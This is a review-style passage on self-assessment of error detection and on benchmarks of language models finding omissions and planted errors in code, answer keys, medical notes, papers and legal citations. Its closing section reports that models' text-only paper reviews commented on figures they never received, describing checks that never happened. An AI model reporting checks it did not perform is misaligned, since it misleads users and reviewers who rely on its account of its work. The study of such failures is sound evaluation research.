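The median relative error was zero, so the developers had no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate themselves. The sign of the error can be confusing, because a developer who believes that there were fewer defects than there really were has overestimated their own detection rate. Rewriting the formula makes this clearer. Each total equals the number of defects found divided by a detection rate, so the number found cancels out:

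relative error = (real detection rate / estimated detection rate) − 1

A quarter of the developers had an error of −0.25 or below, meaning they overestimated their detection rate by at least a third (for example, claiming 80% after finding 60% of the defects). Another quarter had an error of +0.21 or above, which corresponds to claiming 50% or less after finding 60%. The estimates were therefore accurate for the group but often far off for individuals. Some of this scatter was unavoidable because there were so few defects that finding one more or one fewer changed the real detection rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

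People with more experience in the programming language or the application area did not make significantly better estimates, although with a sample of 30, the study could have detected only a fairly strong relationship. The largest estimation error came from a developer who usually worked on a different platform and rated themselves far too low.

El Emam and colleagues quote a 1985 study in which Richard Selby compared people who read code with people who tested it by running it. The correlation between the percentage of faults people estimated they had found and the percentage they had actually found was 0.57 overall and 0.79 for the code readers. People who found more faults therefore tended to give higher estimates. This doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because the correlation would be perfect even if everyone overestimated by exactly 20 percentage points.

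El Emam and colleagues also tested whether the estimates led to better decisions about reinspecting a module. Decisions based on the estimates were almost never worse than the usual practice of never reinspecting, and were far better when the quality standard was strict. But under a very strict standard, nearly every module needs a second inspection. If only one case in 30 deserves to pass, always reinspecting is right 29 times out of 30 without using any estimates, compared with once for never reinspecting. The large improvements are therefore weak evidence of how good the estimates were.

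Spreadsheet errors resemble software defects, and people detect both at about the same rate. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors. Eight experiments with 982 participants in total also gave a detection rate of 63%.

The evidence of overconfidence in this field concerns people who build spreadsheets. Panko found strong overconfidence among these developers (*Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*) and suggested that it may be why they rarely test their finished work (*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, 2003). They were judging whether their own spreadsheets were correct, which is different from estimating how many errors an inspection caught.

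### Why the software inspectors may have done better

The Bosch developers had to estimate the percentage of defects they had found, which required some thought about those they had missed. Glenberg and colleagues' students rated their understanding, which they could do without considering errors they might have missed. The developers also had more training and a checklist, and El Emam and colleagues expected systematic reading to make estimates more precise. Neither group knew how many errors the researchers had planted or received feedback on its results before judging itself. But professional developers regularly see defects turn up later in code they thought was sound, and this may have taught them to expect misses. Because these conditions all differed at once, it's impossible to tell from the studies which of them mattered.

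The developers' estimates may also have been more accurate because the task was of medium difficulty, where the hard–easy effect seen with visual changes would be small. El Emam and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which inspections found 57% of defects on average. Someone who always guessed 60% would be nearly right about those inspections, but about 30 points too high as a BMJ reviewer. Selby's results are evidence against this explanation for code readers, because guesses unrelated to performance would not have produced a correlation of 0.79.

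Inspectors who make an estimate after the search also have information that they lack beforehand. The Bosch developers, for example, knew how many defects they had found and how difficult the code had been to follow.

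## Models looking for what is missing

Unlike a wrong total, an omission leaves nothing on the page to point to, so a reviewer has to know what should be there and notice that it is missing. Three groups of researchers have compared how well language models detect omissions with how well they detect added or altered content. One removed lines from poems and code, another removed words from answer keys, and a third removed facts from medical notes. All three measured what the models caught, but none asked the models to predict how much they would catch.

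### Two copies of the same text

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, set the simplest version of the task. They gave a model a complete original and a copy from which about a tenth of the lines were missing, and told it to list exactly the missing lines. The 4,302 test items use three kinds of material:

- Poems of 100 to 1,000 lines from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books.
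- Sequences of numbers in rising, falling or random order.
- Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from the website GitHub.

The task requires no knowledge of poetry or programming, because the model only has to compare two texts. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could do this in one pass.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P) and detection rate (D):

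F1 = 2 · P · D / (P + D)

If a tenth of a document's lines were missing, a model that listed every line of the original would have a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 10% and an F1 of 18%. But F1 alone doesn't show the detection rate. An F1 of 40% could mean that a model found a quarter of the missing lines and listed nothing else, or that it found all of them and also listed three times as many lines that weren't missing.

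Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score across the three materials, at 71%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 70%. Both models wrote out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. No model scored above 40% on code. The models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

Fu and colleagues also ran three models on texts with added lines instead of missing ones. The table gives the F1 scores for both tasks, and for a third version with a marker where each line was missing.

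| Model | Material | Added lines | Missing lines | Missing lines, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Poems | 99.5% | 73.5% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Code | 97.1% | 35.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Poems | 99.5% | 30.2% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Code | 92.1% | 31.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Poems | 99.5% | 32.8% | 60.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Code | 86.2% | 29.0% | 46.8% |

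On average, models scored 57 points lower at finding missing lines than at finding added ones. But the added lines were about Harry Potter, and the instructions told the model so. A line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem or a piece of code even to someone who has never seen the original, so some of the 57-point gap may exist because the additions were easy to spot. Adding lines by the same poet would have been a fairer comparison.

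The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that many omissions tend to leave long continuous gaps, which a model can fill by copying a run of lines. The scoring probably contributes too. If a model finds 80% of the missing lines and always lists five wrong ones, its F1 is 86% when 100 lines are missing but only 70% when ten are. Either way, a model may do worse on a contract that lacks a single clause than its benchmark score suggests.

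### Whether attention explains the difficulty

Fu and colleagues propose that the difficulty comes from the design of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a "key", a set of numbers used for matching. A mechanism called attention compares each token with the keys of earlier tokens and draws information from the best matches. A line deleted from the copy has no tokens there, so it has no keys there for attention to match.

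They tested this by putting the words "missing line" in angle brackets at every gap. Average F1 across the three materials rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, but less.

One objection to the attention explanation is that the model also receives the original document, where it can attend to the deleted line's keys. But the model still has to establish that the line has no match in the copy, and it may have to check hundreds of lines this way. Attention is poorly suited to this because its weights always add up to 1. Even when nothing matches, some tokens receive the weight, and the model must work out that the best match was a bad one. The objection therefore complicates the attention explanation but doesn't rule it out.

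Besides giving attention something to find, the markers show how many lines are missing and where. The model only needs to find the line before each marker in the original and copy the next one. The markers would help a human reader too. The improvement is therefore consistent with Fu and colleagues' explanation, but also with the simpler one that searching is harder than looking something up.

Reading order might also matter. Both prompts that Fu and colleagues tried put the original first. When a model reads an added line in the copy, it can immediately check the original for that line. But it reads a deleted line before it has seen the copy. Presenting the copy first would turn every omission into an addition without changing either text. If the models then did well, the problem would be the reading order rather than absence itself.

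Reasoning helped a little, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 64% to 71% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 67% to 70%. Gemini's reasoning was on average 5.7 times as long as the document, and Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were reconstructing the original line by line. This would work for literal deletions, but they doubt it would reveal a missing argument or missing evidence.

### Answer keys with words added or removed

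A reviewer often has no complete original to compare with. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on answer keys that were each meant to list every word that can have a certain meaning. The correct lists came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Chen and colleagues prepared 240 keys in three versions: a clean control, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words removed. The reviewing model listed which words to remove and which to add.

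The table shows results for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. A 7B model has 7 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model.

| Model | Extra words caught | Missing words caught | Wrong removals per clean key | Wrong additions per clean key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

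The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the extra words, but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. They proposed about one wrong word for every clean key, so they were not simply reluctant to suggest additions. The largest model caught more of the missing words, but made nearly five times as many wrong additions as the 14B model. Some of the additions counted as wrong may be legitimate, because WordNet doesn't contain every synonym.

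A missing synonym is also hard to find because the model has to think of it. Chen and colleagues removed this difficulty in a second test. They showed the reviewer a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and the key was supposed to contain every word that matched the rule. Any word missing from the key was therefore still in the list. The reviewer was GPT-5.1, which is far stronger than any of the three Qwen models, and it also reviewed the synonym keys.

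| Material | Extra words caught | Clean keys with a wrong removal | Missing words caught | Clean keys with a wrong addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists with a rule | 94% | 64% | 64% | 54% |
| Synonyms | 86% | 65% | 57% | 84% |

GPT-5.1 seems to detect omissions much better than the Qwen models did, but it also altered most of the clean keys. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate. For the word lists, the difference was 30 points for extra words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For synonyms, it was 20 points for additions and −27 for omissions. They conclude that GPT-5.1 detects additions reliably but not omissions.

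The subtraction probably makes GPT-5.1 look worse than it was. To score a detection, the model had to name a particular missing word, but any wrong addition to a clean key counted as a false alarm. Suppose ten words on the list are not in the key. One random addition would match a given missing word only one time in ten, so guessing can't explain a detection rate of 64%. GPT-5.1 did notice many omissions, but it also suggested additions to complete keys so often that a user can learn little from a suggestion about whether anything is missing. The gap between additions and omissions remains with or without the subtraction.

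These results also bear on the attention explanation, because GPT-5.1 caught fewer missing words than extra ones even though every missing word in the lists was visible and the rule for checking it was trivial. Having text to attend to was therefore not enough. Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that the model could apply the rule but often failed to apply it to every word when it had to produce the whole list at once. With reasoning switched off, its F1 was 93% when it was asked about each word separately and 67% when it was asked to list all the fitting words. With a small amount of reasoning, both scores reached about 98%.

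A missing item also poses a logical problem for any reviewer, human or machine. Suppose a reviewer can tell with perfect accuracy whether a word belongs in the key, and checks all three words in it. All three pass, but they would also pass if the full answer had a fourth word. Chen and colleagues conclude that checking what is present can never prove that nothing is missing. A count can help. For example, a contract that mentions five schedules but has four attached is clearly incomplete, but someone still has to work out which schedule is missing.

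If reviewers mainly remove wrong entries from an answer key, each round of review makes the key more precise but leaves its omissions in place. After several rounds, a report of "no problems found" is good evidence that the key has no wrong entries, but weak evidence that it is complete.

### Medical notes with one fact removed

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. An LLM judge, a language model used to assess text, may then compare the note with a transcript. There is no perfect note to use as a reference, so the judge has to decide which parts of the conversation belong in the note.

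Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges can notice what is missing. They work on evaluation tools at Composo, and one of the two methods they recommend is their own, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They released their notes, prompts and judgments, which lets others check most of the work.

They first looked for existing notes that could serve as correct answers, and found none. Two public collections pair mock consultations with notes by clinicians, but all 98 of the notes they audited differed from their own transcripts in some material way, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 such differences per note. They therefore made their own set of 500 note pairs in these steps:

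1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three other model calls checked the list.
2. Fox and colleagues used the list to repair the clinician's note, which became the clean control.
3. They made a flawed version of the clean note with exactly one error. In 298 pairs a fact was missing, and in 202 pairs a statement was new or altered.
4. Models from different families checked that the missing fact had really gone and that the note still read naturally.

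The last step rejected 44% of attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, so Fox and colleagues also kept pairs in which a fragment or a full restatement of the removed fact remained elsewhere.

They then tried eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT-family model without reasoning. The versions combined three choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note was complete. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once, or eight times with the answers averaged.

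The main measure was paired discrimination, which shows how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean control:

paired discrimination = (pairs with the flawed note scored lower + ½ · ties) / all pairs

A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. In practice a judge never sees the clean control, so Fox and colleagues also measured how often each version flagged single notes. The table leaves out five of the 500 pairs, which they excluded because earlier prompt development had used the same consultations.

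| The judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination, added or altered | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | 0–10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | 0–10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
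| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. The first four versions exaggerate this contrast because their judges were not told to look for missing facts, and a note that leaves out an allergy can still be fully supported by the transcript. The last four are a fairer test, but their best result for omissions was still only 0.63.

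### Why rewording and voting failed

When the judge in the yes/no version was told to check completeness, it flagged 40% of the notes with an omission, up from 10%, but also 32% of the clean notes, up from 9%. The instruction mostly made the judge more likely to flag any note. In signal detection terms, its criterion (c) fell from about 1.3 to 0.4, while its sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell the two kinds of notes apart, rose only from about 0.04 to 0.23.

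The same thing happened with texts that contained no omissions. Fox and colleagues used MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled substituted words and statements. Adding "AND complete" to the instructions raised the detection rate from 88% to 97% and the false alarm rate from 53% to 73%. The judge's ability to separate faulty texts from sound ones, measured across all thresholds, hardly changed.

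Averaging eight answers helped even less than changing the instructions. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't add evidence that is missing from every answer. It also makes some results look better than they are. On a scale from 0 to 10, the judge that checked completeness gave both notes the same score in 63% of the omission pairs. Averaging eight scores broke many of these ties, and the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower rose from 27% to 43%. But breaking ties at random would also have raised this share. If ties count as half, the improvement is only five percentage points.

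A judge that Composo used in production had the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line made no improvement. Replacing it with an explicit request to report omissions raised the share of notes with omissions that the judge flagged to 26%, from 13% with the line deleted. The false alarm rate stayed at 12%, so Fox and colleagues, who set a limit of 10%, still consider this judge unusable.

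They also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One of its prompts improved discrimination by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it. Eight pairs improved and three got worse, which could easily have been luck. On 47 new consultations, the prompt scored 2.3 points lower than the original.

### From an open question to a list of checks

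The question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for, so Fox and colleagues split the task into steps that let the judge check for particular facts, such as a clindamycin allergy. A model first reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per note. Another step removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades how serious it would be to leave out each remaining fact. The judge then decides whether the note contains each one.

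The simplest form of this pipeline, without the grading, reached a discrimination of 0.79 on 131 omissions that Fox and colleagues had set aside for testing. To find out why, they gave a single-question judge some of the pipeline's advantages.

| Method | Discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| One open question, no reasoning | 0.57 |
| The same, with the list of facts | 0.63 |
| The same, with reasoning but no list | 0.67 |
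| The same, with the list and reasoning | 0.70 |
| A separate present-or-absent verdict on each fact | 0.79 |

Having the list accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.57 to 0.79, and Fox and colleagues attribute the rest to the separate verdicts. The smaller steps are uncertain because the judge in the first row varied between 0.51 and 0.60 over three runs. But the pattern resembles Chen and colleagues' result with the word lists, where GPT-5.1 did much better judging one word at a time.

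Results also depend on how the verdicts are used. Fox and colleagues caught more omissions by flagging any note that lacked a fact graded critical than by flagging notes that contained a low percentage of the listed facts. With the same verdicts and the same false alarm rate of 2.1%, the first rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission and the second caught 7.6%. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the percentage by less than three points, and even good notes leave some facts out. On average, clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

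The quality of the list matters too. A cruder version that they wrote themselves listed about 62 unaudited facts per consultation and flagged any note that missed any of them. It flagged 99% of the clean notes. A doctor's note can legitimately leave out some of what the patient and doctor said, so a usable list has to contain only what the note should include.

The second successful method was one of the prompts rewritten by GEPA, which told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The prompt had not helped when the judge had to answer without reasoning, because the judge had no room to make the list. With reasoning switched on, it worked in a single call. The judge scored each note from 0 to 10, and Fox and colleagues flagged any note that scored below 10.

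The pipeline may work because it copies the way the notes were made. Fox and colleagues had created the omissions by listing facts from the transcript, and some steps used the same models. They answer that the cruder version, which had its own prompts and used a different model to list the facts, ranked the pairs about as well. Fox, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best single-question judge disagreed. He agreed with the pipeline every time, without knowing which judgment was which. This evidence is weak because it covers only ten notes and Fox designed the study, and no outside clinician has repeated the comparison.

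### What the best methods still miss

| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

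Both methods missed most of the flawed notes. If the pipeline also flagged notes that lacked a less important fact, it would catch 59% of the flawed notes, but it would also flag 36% of the clean ones, because good notes often leave such facts out.

Omissions were hardest to detect when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. Of 57 notes that had lost the main statement of a fact but kept another mention, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Fox and colleagues still treat these as omissions because the surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor might not look, though one can argue that nothing is missing if a careful reader would still find the information. Without these notes, the detection rates would be 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt.

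If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact and both rates held, the single prompt would flag 37 of those notes and about 56 of the other 900. That means 40% of its flags would be correct. Of the 907 notes it didn't flag, 63 would lack an important fact, so the absence of a flag would lower the chance of an omission only from 10% to 7%.

The rates did not hold on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, and 87 of those notes had a confirmed omission.

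| Method | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection rates and false alarms both rose, because real notes leave out many more facts than the artificial clean controls. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier check had missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of the others.

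A plain judge's performance also depends on the model. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight versions with a model from Google's Gemini family. Discrimination was again much better for added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than for omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But one of the two Gemini versions flagged about 20% of the notes that had an omission, with false alarms between 1% and 4%, which none of the GPT versions had achieved. The Gemini model couldn't run without reasoning, which may explain some of the difference.

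Physicians may not share the models' particular difficulty catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Joshua Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The physicians' task was too different from the models' for a direct comparison. But if the result holds more widely, experience checking other people's work would be a poor guide to a model's mistakes, because the model could catch nearly every altered fact and still overlook most omitted ones.

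### What an accurate self-assessment would have to distinguish

To find out whether these models overestimate themselves, researchers would have to ask them for separate predictions for additions and omissions. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the extra words and 15% of the missing ones, so it would catch about half of the errors on keys with equal numbers of both. A single prediction of 50% would seem accurate, although it would be about 35 points too low for extra words and 35 points too high for missing ones. Pooling the two versions of the card trick hid errors in the same way.

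Even when predicting only how well it would catch omissions, a model could be badly wrong if it misjudged what kind of omissions it would face. The single prompt flagged 53% of the medical notes from which a fact had completely disappeared, 28% of those in which a fragment survived, and 7% of those that fully restated it. A model would also have to predict its false alarms. Qwen2.5-72B found more missing words than the smaller models, but a user who accepted all its suggestions would end up with many wrong entries.

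The judges' scores are not a substitute for such predictions, because they rate the note and not the judge's chance of having overlooked something. In at least two of its three runs, the single-prompt judge gave 10 out of 10 to 63% of the notes with an omission. A judge could give a note a perfect score and still estimate that one note in three has a gap it didn't detect.

Researchers could extend the method of adding up probabilities for unflagged passages to cover omissions by having the model state, for each fact on a list, the probability that the note leaves it out. This would miss any fact not on the list, but that gap may be small for medical notes. In a check on 27 consultations, the method Fox and colleagues used to list facts recovered 646 of the 650 that human authors had written down. For a contract or a research paper, no transcript sets out what the document should contain,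 so the list could be incomplete and the model would have no way to detect it.

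## Models reviewing scientific papers with planted errors

A scientific paper is harder to check than an answer key because it mixes prose with equations, tables and figures, and almost any part of it can be wrong. In 2026, several research groups planted errors in papers and counted how many of them language models reported. Overall detection rates ranged from about 10% to about 80%, apart from two small specialised models that caught less than 3%. None of the studies asked a model to predict its detection rate, so they can't show whether the models overestimated their ability to catch errors.

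### Detection rates of around 70%

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting clauses. He chose the errors from a list of 62 types, ranging from wrong statistics to unjustified causal claims. Two commercial review tools and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reviewed the papers. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught the most errors, 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30.

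Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found almost the same top detection rate with different papers and errors. They planted false claims, broken arguments, flawed experimental designs and small changes to equations in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when it reviewed each paper in one go, and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a program that gives the model one passage at a time, with the neighbouring passages and a summary of the paper so far.

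In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 180 in 15 machine-learning papers. They spread the errors over three copies of each paper and kept a fourth copy unaltered as a control. Their own system, Skepthical, combines models from three companies with software that checks equations and arithmetic. It also downloads cited papers to check whether they support the text. Skepthical caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 alone, with long instructions, caught 61% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

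In all three studies, language models decided whether a review had caught an error, and they may have counted slightly too many catches. One member of Zubeldia and colleagues' team checked 132 of these decisions by hand, all from one paper, and disagreed with five, all cases where the models had counted a catch and the human did not. The detection rate on that paper was 35% by the models' count and 31% by the human's.

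Different models caught partly different errors. Litvak's general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. Nguyen and colleagues' six models, run inside OpenAIReview, together caught 83.3% of the planted errors.

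Litvak ran each of the general-purpose models three times, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. If a model with a 71% detection rate missed errors at random, three runs together would catch about 98%. Each model therefore seems to miss much the same errors every time, so getting the same list from a second check is little evidence that the list is complete.

### More flags, more errors caught

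Systems that raised more findings generally caught more of the planted errors, as these results from Litvak's test show.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Findings raised | Findings per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
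| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

The number of findings a model raised was only loosely related to the number of planted errors it caught. GPT-5.5 raised 192 more findings without reasoning than with it but caught five fewer errors, though Litvak warns that differences of a few errors mean little in a sample of 100. The original papers also had faults of their own, and nobody checked the findings that matched no planted error, so the share of findings that were correct is unknown.

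Reviewer3 also did poorly in Nguyen and colleagues' test, with a detection rate of 26.5%. Another program, coarse, caught 21% of the errors when it used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the same model without the program caught 31%. Both programs give only the five to ten most important comments per paper. If a paper has 20 errors, a list that short will leave out at least half of them, even if the model detected them all. A low detection rate can therefore result from a limit on the review's length.

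Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of flags on their clean controls that were clearly false, which corresponds to precision rather than the false alarm rate. Excluding two small specialised models, this share was below 9% for every system in astrophysics. In machine learning, it was between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three models that reviewed papers alone with long instructions. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable: 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

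These shares may be too low because Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clear-cut flags and did not treat ambiguous ones as false. The three models that judged the flags agreed only moderately on general ones, such as a claimed contradiction between sections, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58. Correlations were about 0.9 when the judges could compare flags with a record of the planted errors.

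### The type of error and its severity

Zubeldia and colleagues planted four types of errors at three levels of severity. A subtle citation error slightly misquotes a figure from another paper, while a blatant one reverses that paper's conclusion. Numerical errors range from a small mismatch between the abstract and the main text to percentages that add up to 115%. The table shows average detection rates for all the reviewers except the two small specialised models.

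| Error type | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Mathematics | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
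| General | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Blatant errors were the easiest to catch in every row, but "clear" general errors were harder than "subtle" ones. The subtle ones were mostly typos and similar slips visible within a single sentence. The clear ones included methods that did not match the results, which a reviewer can notice only by comparing two parts of the paper. More severe errors are therefore not always easier to notice, and correcting many typos is poor evidence that a reviewer would have caught a contradiction between sections.

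Results for the same broad type of error can also differ between studies. With long instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 76% of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers and 91% of those in machine learning papers. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, it caught only 47% of the small changes to equations, even inside OpenAIReview, compared with 83% of false claims and 85% of flawed experiments. OpenAIReview's running summary helped GPT-5.5 catch errors that depended on distant parts of a paper, but it hardly helped with the equations, where GPT-5.5 caught 46% without it.

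### The right case, the wrong page

Legal citations let researchers vary how subtle an error is without changing the task. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models a paragraph from a court opinion or a lawyer's brief, along with the source it cited, and asked whether the source supported the claim. Verma made false citations by replacing the cited case with an unrelated one, replacing it with another case from the same document, or changing only the page number. The table gives results on court opinions for five of the 14 model configurations.

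| Model | Unrelated case caught | Case from same document caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

All five models caught nearly every unrelated case but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. A wrong page usually concerns the same dispute and area of law, and Verma found that models accepted this overlap as support. The models caught more of the wrong pages in briefs, at 52% to 83% across all configurations.

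GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but also flagged a third of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong pages and was much less willing to flag anything, but it was better at telling wrong pages from valid citations. d′, which measures that ability, works out at about 0.7 for GPT-4o and 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is approximate because the valid citations included some without page numbers.

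Some wrong pages may have supported the claim by chance, which would make the measured rates too low. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels in 84% to 88% of cases on average. The task was also easier than reviewing a whole brief, because the model judged one citation at a time and was given the relevant page.

### Telling a model to cross-check

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. He tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two older open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When simply asked for a review, they caught 12.1% of the errors on average, among the lowest overall rates for general-purpose models with an ordinary prompt. They caught 22.2% when the prompt also told them to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and to check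 claims about figures against the images.

The instruction nearly doubled the detection rate, but it may also have made the models more likely to flag text whether or not it was wrong. Alharbi used it only on papers with planted errors, so there are no clean controls to show whether false alarms also rose.

Verma rewrote his prompt to make the model confirm that quoted words appeared on the cited page and that this page supported the claim. On court opinions, this raised the detection rate for wrong pages by 10 to 28 percentage points. The share of valid citations flagged also rose for every model, by 1 to 25 points. These rates can be used to calculate d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes wrong citations from valid ones. It changed by 0.3 or less for all 14 configurations, rising a little for most and falling for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the improvement therefore came from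 models flagging citations more readily.

Zubeldia and colleagues compared two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. Claude Code, in the last row, is a program that lets Claude Opus 4.7 run code and fetch papers.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long instructions |
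|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

With the one-sentence prompt, the three models differed by about 50 points on the same papers. Long instructions helped the weakest model most. A much shorter, 471-word prompt that mainly listed the kinds of error to look for produced most of the same improvement. But in astrophysics, 17% to 27% of the models' flags with the shorter prompt were false, far more than with the long instructions.

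Claude Code did worse than the plain model when it had only the one-sentence prompt. In the astrophysics runs, it read the paper and wrote its report without using its tools. With long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check calculations but never downloaded a cited paper, though it could have. A model that predicted its detection rate from the tools it has would therefore be relying on checks it might not run.

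Two small models built for reviewing papers did worst, catching less than 3% of the errors in both fields. One of them, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, which suggests that a model can learn what a review looks like without learning to find errors.

### Checks that never took place

Alharbi gave the models some papers with their figures and others as text only. The review form had a field for comments on figures, with instructions to write "not assessable" if the model had received none. Alharbi reports that half of the text-only reviews described figures anyway. The text of a paper often discusses its figures, so some of these descriptions may have been partly right, but the models could not have checked them.

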